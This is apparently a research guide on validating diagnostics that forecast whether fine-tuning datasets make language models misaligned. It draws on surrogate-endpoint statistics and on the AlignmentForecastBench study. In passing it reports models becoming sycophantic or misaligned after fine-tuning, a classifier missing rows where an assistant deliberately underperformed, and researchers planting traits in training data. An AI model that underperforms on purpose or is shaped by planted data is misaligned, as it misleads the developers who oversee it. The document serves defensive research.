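A diagnostic that rejects every dataset never misses a harmful one, so the developer also has to consider false alarms. How likely a warning is to be correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of datasets in actual use that are harmful.

Suppose a diagnostic flags 70% of harmful datasets and 30% of harmless ones, which would make it about as accurate as Chen and colleagues' forecaster. If 50 of 1,000 datasets are harmful, it flags 35 of them and 285 harmless ones, so only about 11% of the datasets it flags are harmful.

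| Base rate | Warnings that are right | Passed datasets that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 22% | 40% | 11% |
| 5% | 11% | 2% |

The diagnostic is the same in every row. In the last row, a dataset that passes looks quite safe mainly because only 5% of datasets are harmful in the first place.

The middle row uses the base rate in the test by Chen and colleagues. Five of their nine test datasets were designed to contain flawed answers, so the rate could be lower for ordinary data. The rate also depends on the model, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code. A team that validates the diagnostic on equal numbers of harmful and harmless datasets will see far more correct warnings than a developer who mostly handles ordinary data.

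A forecaster that can give several warnings per dataset is more likely to raise a false alarm. Chen and colleagues' forecaster covers 16 failure modes. If each had a 30% false alarm rate and the errors were independent, a developer who rejected a dataset after any warning would reject 99.7% of harmless ones (1 - 0.7¹⁶). The errors are not independent, because the forecaster relies mostly on one overall rating of the dataset, but covering many failure modes would still add some false alarms.

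### Put a price on each error

Let p be the probability that a dataset is harmful, given its score. Training on it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 - p) × C_alarm, where C_miss is the harm from using a bad dataset and C_alarm is the loss from discarding a good one. Rejecting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

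If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for rejecting a dataset is 1/21, or 4.8%. At a base rate of 5%, the diagnostic in the table is useful because flagged datasets are above the threshold (11%) and passed ones are below it (2%). At a base rate of 22%, both groups are above it (40% and 11%), so the developer should reject every dataset whatever its score, even though the score is still informative.

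### Learn from surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long based decisions on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters, usually because they are available sooner. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure or tumour size instead of survival.

Doctors once expected that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs encainide and flecainide for their effect on heart rhythm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. Lane and Tinker (2017) suggest in *Have the Findings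 from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* that the drugs slowed electrical signals in the heart, which made other dangerous rhythms easier to start.

A developer who edits a dataset until its score falls may make a similar mistake, because the edit can lower the score without removing the cause of the misalignment. Chen and colleagues tried such an edit, using their forecasts to help choose which rows to remove from a public dataset. On multiple-choice questions, which are themselves a surrogate for how a model behaves in conversation, the models trained on the filtered data generally showed less misalignment than those trained on the full data. But in an automated audit of open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without, and the error bars overlapped.

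#### Two levels of validation

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed checking a surrogate at two levels. For patient j in trial i, let S be the surrogate, T the true outcome, and Z an indicator that is 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the comparison:

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

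Each trial has its own baselines, μ, and treatment effects, α on the surrogate and β on the outcome. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the two ε terms, and is high if patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the outcome, after allowing for trial and treatment. In its simpler version, the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between α and β across trials, so it is high when treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Predicting the effect of a new treatment requires the trial-level relation.

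For a diagnostic, test questions are like patients and datasets are like trials, so a developer who must choose a dataset needs trial-level evidence.

Buyse and colleagues applied the method to ovarian cancer to test whether the time until the disease progresses can replace survival as an outcome. They had 1,194 patients but only four trials, which were too few, so they divided the data by treatment centre where they could, which gave 50 units. The R² was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level, and they accepted time to progression as a surrogate for survival. But all four trials compared the same two drug combinations, so n is closer to one than to 50 for a claim about new kinds of treatment.

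In a trial on an eye disease, they rejected vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year because R² was only 0.69 at the trial level and 0.48 at the individual level. An R² of 0.69 corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, which many papers on diagnostics would report as a success. They require a surrogate to predict the treatment effect precisely enough to distinguish worthwhile effects from others. The running example failed the same test, with its interval of -2% to 32%.

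#### A marker that works for patients but not for treatments

Some patients with early breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If no tumour remains at surgery, the patient has had a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. At any given time, patients with a complete response had less than half the risk of a relapse or similar event compared with patients without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across trials, the treatments' effects on the response rate hardly predicted their effects on these later events (R² of 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.25).

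A newer analysis used survival as the outcome and found much the same. *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials* (Conforti, Nekljudova and colleagues, 2025) reports an R² of 0.07 across 15 treatment comparisons. The interval is wide, from 0 to 0.48, even with 12,247 patients, because its width depends mainly on the number of comparisons.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives three reasons why the levels can disagree, and each has a counterpart in fine-tuning:

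- A treatment can affect survival without affecting the marker. Similarly, a dataset can misalign a model in a way that the diagnostic doesn't measure.
- Healthier patients may do better on both the marker and survival, whatever treatment they get. Some test questions may likewise draw harmful answers from any model.
- Doctors may treat patients more aggressively if the marker is bad, which weakens its link with survival. Developers who clean up datasets with high scores would weaken the diagnostic's link with misalignment in the same way.

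A surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between progression and survival was 0.98 across ten older trials, but only 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials, after more treatments had become available for patients whose disease had progressed. A diagnostic could similarly lose accuracy when developers adopt new models or training methods.

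Other surrogates have tracked the final outcome well. The same paper reports a trial-level R² of 0.85 between survival without a relapse and overall survival in one type of early breast cancer, although that figure excludes one outlying trial. Using the surrogate could halve the time such a trial takes.

#### A formal threshold

*Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* describes the German agency IQWiG's rule for the correlation between treatment effects. The agency requires the lower confidence limit of r to exceed 0.85, and it does not accept a surrogate on this basis if the upper limit is below 0.7. The running example's interval, 0.06 to 0.99, meets neither condition. To get the lower limit above 0.85, the team would need about 114 datasets with the same r of 0.894, or 15 with an r of 0.95.

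For cases in between, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the outcome. In the running example, the equivalent is a score of 0.86, above which the whole prediction interval is over 5%.

Regulators don't always demand this much. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 British appraisals of cancer drugs, which relied on 37 surrogates. It found that only two quantified the relation between surrogate and final outcome.

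### Match the evidence to the use

The FDA accepts a complete response as grounds for accelerated approval of a breast cancer drug, but still requires evidence on long-term outcomes for full approval. Likewise, weak evidence for a diagnostic is easier to justify when a proper test will follow its use than when none will.

Ordering datasets for closer inspection needs the least evidence. If the developer eventually inspects every dataset and tests every trained model, a bad order wastes only some time. It does more harm if the inspectors run out of time before reaching the datasets at the bottom of the list. For normally distributed data, a diagnostic with true correlation ρ puts two random datasets in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is about 80% if ρ is 0.8, 60% if ρ is 0.3, and 52% if ρ is 0.06, the lower end of the running example's interval.

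A diagnostic used to reject datasets before training needs a tolerable false alarm rate. A developer with plenty of similar data may not mind discarding many good datasets, but a hospital with only one dataset for its task probably would. False alarms also tend to go unnoticed, because nobody trains on a rejected dataset and finds out it was harmless.

Using the diagnostic to skip audits after training requires by far the strongest evidence. Suppose a developer trains one model on each of 1,000 datasets, 50 of which make the model misaligned, and an audit catches 90% of misaligned models. If the developer audits every model, five misaligned ones go undetected. If the developer audits only the models whose datasets were flagged by the diagnostic with the 70% detection rate, 15 misaligned models are never audited, and the audit misses three or four of the other 35. The developer runs 680 fewer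 audits but releases almost four times as many misaligned models.

The team wouldn't know the detection rate this precisely. If its diagnostic had missed none of five harmful datasets in validation, the miss rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 45%, and anywhere from five to about 25 misaligned models could escape.

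## Design a validation that can support the claim

No further analysis of five datasets can show that a diagnostic is fit to decide which models a developer trains. The team needs a new study, and it has to settle most of the details before the first training run. In order, the steps are:

1. Name the population of datasets and models that the claim is about, such as customer-service datasets of up to 5,000 rows and open models fine-tuned with LoRA.
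2. Sample datasets and models from that population, including harmless, borderline and harmful data.
3. If the diagnostic has settings to tune, tune them on datasets and models that will not be in the test.
4. Write down the final score, the outcome, the analysis and the baselines, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.
5. Score the test datasets and put dated forecasts on record.
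6. Train the models and measure the outcomes.
7. Compare the forecasts with the outcomes, and see whether trivial baselines such as answer length do as well on the same cases.

Sampling is difficult because nobody knows how harmful a dataset is until a model has trained on it. The team can roughly sort the candidates by apparent harm, using a content filter or a quick reading, and draw some from each level. It should not sort them by the diagnostic's own score, because choosing widely spaced scores raises r. Borderline datasets matter most because a developer would hesitate over those.

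The team should include ordinary harmless datasets in the sample if the developer would screen such data, but it should still leave specially built controls out of the correlation. If harmful data are more common in the sample than in real use, the team also has to recalculate the share of warnings that are correct, using the base rate in real use.

A claim about new models needs held-out models as well as held-out datasets. If the developer will keep using one model, held-out datasets are enough.

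### How many datasets

Fisher's interval gives the number of independent datasets, n, that the team needs. Suppose it expects a correlation of r and wants the lower end of the 95% interval to be above r₀:

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96}{\operatorname{atanh}(r) - \operatorname{atanh}(r_0)}\right)^2$$

For r = 0.8 and r₀ = 0.5, the difference in the denominator is 1.099 - 0.549 = 0.549, so n is 15.7, which rounds up to 16 datasets. But this assumes that the observed correlation is exactly 0.8. If 0.8 is the true value, the observed correlation will be lower in about half of studies with 16 datasets, and those studies will miss the target. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 gives the team an 80% chance of success.

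| Expected r | Lower end to exceed | Datasets if the observed r is as expected | Datasets for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 16 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 30 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 31 | 60 |

The expected r has to allow for noise in the measured outcomes. A diagnostic that would correlate at 0.9 with perfectly measured outcomes will correlate at about 0.8 if the outcomes have a reliability of 0.8, so the team should plan with the second row. The team also needs one more dataset for each property it wants to adjust for, such as length.

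### A mixed model for datasets, models and seeds

A study with several models and seeds has several outcomes per dataset. The team can average them into one number per dataset, or it can fit a mixed model, which uses every outcome and estimates where the variation comes from:

$$y_{dms} = \beta_0 + \beta x_d + u_d + v_m + w_{dm} + \varepsilon_{dms}$$

Here y is the outcome for dataset d, model m and seed s, x is the diagnostic score, and β is the slope that the team wants to know. The remaining terms are deviations from the line:

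- u is how much more harmful a dataset is than its score implies.
- v is a model's general tendency to misbehave, whatever the data.
- w is a model's unusual reaction to one particular dataset.
- ε is the effect of the seed, along with any remaining noise.

The slope is a fixed effect, a single number that the analysis estimates for its own sake. The deviations are random effects, so the analysis treats them as draws from a wider population and estimates how much they vary. According to *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, random effects allow predictions for groups outside the study, whereas fixed effects apply only to the groups in it. In lme4, a package for the statistics program R, the formula is `rate ~ score + (1|dataset) + (1|model) + (1|dataset:model)`.

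If the team trains M models with S seeds each on every dataset, the variance of the estimated slope is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\beta}) = \frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_w^2/M + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/(MS)}{\sum_d (x_d - \bar{x})^2}$$

Averaging over models and seeds reduces the contributions of w and ε but leaves u unchanged. The general tendency v drops out because it shifts all of a model's outcomes together. The denominator grows only with more datasets or a wider spread of scores.

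In the running example, the variance around the line is about 24, which gives the slope of 30.7 a standard error of 8.9. Suppose that 12 of this variance comes from u, 6 from w and 6 from ε. Training four models with two seeds each on the same five datasets would take 40 runs and reduce the standard error to 6.9. One run on each of 40 datasets with a similar spread of scores would reduce it to about 3. The team would still need several models to find out whether the relation holds in more than one model.

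#### Choosing the effects

Leaving out u is the most serious mistake, because the analysis then treats eight models trained on one dataset as if each had been trained on a different one. One of the four inputs to Chen and colleagues' forecaster is the model's rate of misbehaviour before training. The p-value for that input was 0.003 when they treated all cases as independent and 0.09 when they allowed for shared datasets.

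Leaving out a random effect can also make a result look more uncertain than it is. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on the same 1,497 questions. The first analysis had a random effect for each subject but none for each question, so it ignored that the models had answered the same questions. Adding a random effect for each question reduced the standard error of a difference between models from 0.0157 to 0.0130.

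With only one run per combination of dataset and model, the analysis can't separate w from seed noise. *DEPART* (2026), a study of 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, left out the three-way interaction for this reason. Repeating some runs with a second seed solves this problem.

Random effects also need enough groups. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling* recommends at least five, because with fewer the estimated variance may collapse to zero. This happened in a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, where the software reported no clustering although the data were weakly clustered. In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) also warn that the variance estimate can be imprecise with few groups. The slope may be less affected. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* cites simulations in which slopes were generally no more biased with three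 groups than with five.

A team with two or three models can therefore give each one its own fixed baseline and limit its claim to those models. It can't do the same for datasets if each has only one score, because separate baselines would account for all the differences between datasets and leave nothing for the score to explain.

For outcomes near 0%, it is better to model individual answers, each of which is either misaligned or not. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models carry grammatical patterns from one language to another, modeled individual answers from 72 training runs (24 conditions with three seeds each). Its statistical model has a random effect for each run, because answers from the same trained model resemble each other, and another for each test item, because every trained model answered the same items.

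### AUROC and Brier score

If the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a dataset is harmful, the usual measures are AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful dataset scores higher, with a tie counting as half, so the team can calculate it by hand when there are only a few datasets.

Suppose a rate above 8% counts as harmful in the running example. Datasets B, D and E are then harmful and A and C are harmless, which makes six pairs of one harmful and one harmless dataset. The diagnostic ranks five of them correctly, all but B and C, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Each pair contributes 0.17, so a small change in one dataset's score could change the AUROC a lot.

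AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. But a developer who weighs the cost of a miss against the cost of a false alarm needs the probabilities themselves to be right. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between forecast and result:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Here p̂ is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

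A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. If 22% of cases are positive, always forecasting 22% gives 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17, even though that forecast doesn't distinguish positive cases from negative ones.

### AlignmentForecastBench

Chen and colleagues designed their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, in much the same way. It covers 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets are synthetic and target one failure each, such as invented statistics in medical answers. Six contain harmless questions and answers on subjects like astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and ten of those 16 have bad examples mixed in.

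The outcome comes from multiple-choice questions, 200 for each failure mode. Each has four answers, exactly one of them misaligned, and the model answers it 20 times. A case consists of a model, a dataset and a failure mode, and Chen and colleagues say that the failure emerged if the case meets two conditions:

1. The model chose misaligned answers more often after fine-tuning, with p below 0.05 in a test that compares each question with itself.
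2. The average increase exceeded the model's normal drift, which they measured by fine-tuning it on the six harmless datasets.

The first condition alone would be too lenient, because with 200 questions an increase of half a percentage point can be significant. The threshold for the second condition is the mean drift plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They set the multiple for each model so that harmless datasets left out of the calculation would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time.

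For the test, they held out the five most capable models and nine datasets, so every test case combines a new model with new data. They trained 27 of the 45 possible pairs, which gave 426 cases. They had also used one of the held-out datasets, on health, to set the thresholds. They recalculated the thresholds without it, which changed eight labels and raised the AUROC by 0.002.

| Forecast based on | AUROC |
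|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' forecaster | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs | 0.785 |
| Leading models, shown how weaker models turned out after training on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| How often each failure mode emerged in earlier runs | 0.713 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Leading models, simply asked for a probability | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| The untrained model's own rate of misbehaviour | 0.410 |

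The best forecaster's Brier score was 0.134. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 cases, so always forecasting that base rate would have scored 0.173. Forecasting each failure mode's own background rate scored 0.153. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the best forecaster, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always forecasting the base rate. A developer could have used its forecasts to order datasets for inspection but should not have relied on them as probabilities.

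The result of 0.410 for the untrained model's behaviour is below chance. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to defining the outcome as an increase from the starting rate, because a model that starts higher tends to show a smaller increase. Other teams that use a change as their outcome should expect the same bias against this baseline.

#### The number of held-out datasets

Six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat (three with sycophantic examples added and three without), so the test has only four independent datasets for a claim about new sources of data.

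The number of datasets matters more than usual here because three of the forecaster's four inputs are the same for every model. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. For a given failure mode, its forecasts for different models trained on the same dataset are therefore nearly the same.

The published error bars do not account for this. They run from an AUROC of 0.774 to 0.827, one standard error either way. They come from resampling the 426 cases as if they were independent. Resampling whole datasets would be more appropriate, although an interval from so few would be very rough.

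Chen and colleagues provide a better guide by repeating the procedure with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, well above chance, so the forecaster does appear to work on new data of these kinds. But a team that uses it on its own datasets should expect a much less predictable result than the error bars imply.

#### From questions to conversations

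Multiple-choice answers may not show how a model behaves in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to filter UltraChat, the benefit on the multiple-choice questions did not clearly carry over to the audit of conversations. In that audit, GPT-5.5 held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, using 100 scenarios for each of 15 failure modes, and rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was.

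The intervals became about three times as wide after allowing for similar scores within a failure mode, and none of the fine-tuned versions then differed clearly from the untrained model. In shorter conversations of up to ten turns, the filtered version looked slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Each version came from a single training run, so variation between seeds could be larger than any of these differences.

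The audit doesn't refute the forecasts, because the unfiltered data did very little harm for filtering to prevent. But the AUROC of 0.801 is evidence only about how well the forecasts predict multiple-choice answers, so a team that cares about conversations should measure outcomes in conversations from the start.

#### From datasets to rows

A forecaster that ranks datasets well may still be poor at finding the harmful rows within a dataset. Filtering removed 244 of 1,000 UltraChat rows, so Chen and colleagues also deleted 244 rows at random for comparison. The table shows how much fine-tuning increased misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, in percentage points.

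| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering did better than random deletion on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. On a fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning added almost no misalignment in any version. Most of the differences were around one point or less, so the data again contained little to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of the rows with sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

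Filtering also depends on whether a classifier can detect the bad rows. In a mixture of good and bad examples, a classifier found at most 9% of the rows in which the assistant deliberately underperformed, and only 21% when it was given the forecasts.

### Compare with small training runs

A developer who doesn't trust a diagnostic could train a small model on the data and see what happens. To be worth using, a diagnostic should work better than this or take much less compute.

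In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small training runs can guide the choice of pretraining data. They trained 1,050 models, covering 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, 25 text corpora, and three seeds for each combination. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size was also better at 1 billion parameters, based on the average score of three full runs on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. They call the share of correct choices decision accuracy.

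Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training one of these models takes roughly 2% of the computing power needed for a 1-billion-parameter model. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes used computing power no more efficiently than this simple comparison.

An accuracy of 80% is about what a diagnostic with a true correlation of 0.8 would achieve. The 25 corpora make 300 pairs, but for a claim about new corpora the sample size is at most 25. It is smaller if one counts sources, because many of the corpora are filtered or mixed versions of the same few collections. Even so, few studies have compared this many training sets under controlled conditions. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours, far more than fine-tuning 25 models would take.

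Decision accuracy differed greatly between tests, depending on how far apart the corpora were and how much results varied between seeds. Magnusson and colleagues could sometimes improve it by measuring the small models differently. On two programming tests, the small models almost never answered correctly, so accuracy was useless for comparing corpora, but the probability a model gave to the correct answer predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time. A team validating a diagnostic could similarly record average alignment scores as well as the share of answers below a cutoff, provided it names its main outcome in advance.

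#### Training settings

The best dataset can depend on the training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on two versions of a web corpus, one with duplicates removed more strictly. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, reversed which version was better. They therefore object to the common practice of using the same settings for every dataset, because developers normally tune the settings to the data.

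The proposed remedy is to train the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between their results and those of a tuned 1-billion-parameter model to more than 0.95. The outcome measured was how well the models predicted held-out text. The method probably would not work for misalignment, because emergent misalignment tends to appear late in fine-tuning, and a model that barely changes may never show it.

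The problem may also not appear in small models at all. Only the largest open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned on insecure code under both seeds. A validation should therefore use models and settings close to those the developer will use, and its report should state what they were.

### Change the data and retrain

Even a strong correlation on held-out datasets doesn't show that what the diagnostic measures causes the misalignment. An interventional test comes closer. The team edits a dataset so that its score changes, trains on the new version, and sees whether the outcome follows. The steps are:

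1. Edit the dataset to lower its score, while keeping its length, format and number of rows the same.
2. Make a second version with the same number of edits in rows chosen at random.
3. Recompute the scores and record a forecast for each version.
4. Train the same model on the original and both edited versions, and compare the outcomes.

The version with random edits shows how much of the effect comes from editing itself. Chen and colleagues used random deletion for the same purpose, and without it their filtering would have looked successful on GPT-4.1.

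This test can work with fewer datasets than a correlation needs, because each dataset serves as its own control. If the edits had no effect, each outcome would be equally likely to rise or fall. With five datasets, the probability of all five outcomes moving in the forecast direction would be 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

#### Planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in training data to test ways of controlling what a model learns from it. They chose five traits, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. For each trait, they took about 5% of the example answers used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B and rewrote them to show it. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which the preferred answer showed the trait. The model learned all five traits. It mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of reasoning and knowledge questions.

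They then repeated the preference training with four methods of suppressing the trait:

- Inoculation prompting added a request for the trait to the training prompts.
- Activation steering pushed the model's activations towards the trait during training, so that the model had less need to learn it.
- Reward shaping subtracted a measure of the trait from the training signal.
- Token filtering excluded the words that expressed the trait.

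All four reduced the traits, although token filtering was less reliable for those that affect the style of a whole answer.

The researchers planted examples in about 5% of the data and left the rest alone, so those examples must have caused the trait. They then weakened the trait by suppressing the same part of the training signal. A correlation across datasets cannot provide this evidence of cause and effect, because confounders might explain the correlation.

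But the researchers knew which traits to look for and built a detector for each from examples written to show it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a diagnostic would have detected the trait in unfamiliar data.

They came closer to that with four unwanted behaviours their tool had found in a real preference dataset, such as flattering users who propose dubious physics. Preference training strengthened all four. The best suppression method reduced each one on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented web links in answers on sensitive topics. They suggest that the other behaviours are too entangled with the rest of what the model learns. For example, filtering out examples of questionable fan fiction did not fully stop the model from producing more of it, possibly because earlier training contained many similar examples.

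An edit can also change more than the team intended. When Bhalla and colleagues suppressed one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too. If an edit lowers both the score and the misalignment, it could have reduced the misalignment by changing something related to what the score measures.

### A plan for 12 to 24 runs

A team that can do only 12 to 24 runs should make a narrower claim, such as that the diagnostic ranks new datasets of one kind for one model under one training recipe. Most of the runs should use different datasets, with a few repeats to measure seed noise.

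| Total runs | Datasets | Repeats with a new seed | Edited versions | 95% interval if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 18 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 to 0.93 |

Two repeats can reveal only very large seed noise, and four give a rough estimate of it. The edited versions should come from the datasets with the highest scores, because a dataset that does no harm leaves no room for improvement. Even if all four outcomes fall as forecast, the one-sided p-value is 1/16 (about 0.06), so the result is only suggestive. This budget leaves no runs for random edits.

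Before training anything, the team can compute its score on the datasets from AlignmentForecastBench, which Chen and colleagues have released, and compare the score with the outcomes in those datasets. If the diagnostic fails there, the team will have found out before spending any of its budget. If it succeeds, the team can use those datasets to settle the formula and reserve its own datasets for the test.

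The report should state the number of datasets, the interval, the best baseline, the seed noise and the limits of the claim. With invented figures, a team that used 24 runs could write:

> Across 16 customer-service datasets from separate sources, a score that we fixed before training correlated with one model's rate of misaligned answers at r = 0.80 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.93), compared with 0.45 for answer length. The rate varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. We have not tested other models or whether the score can replace an audit.
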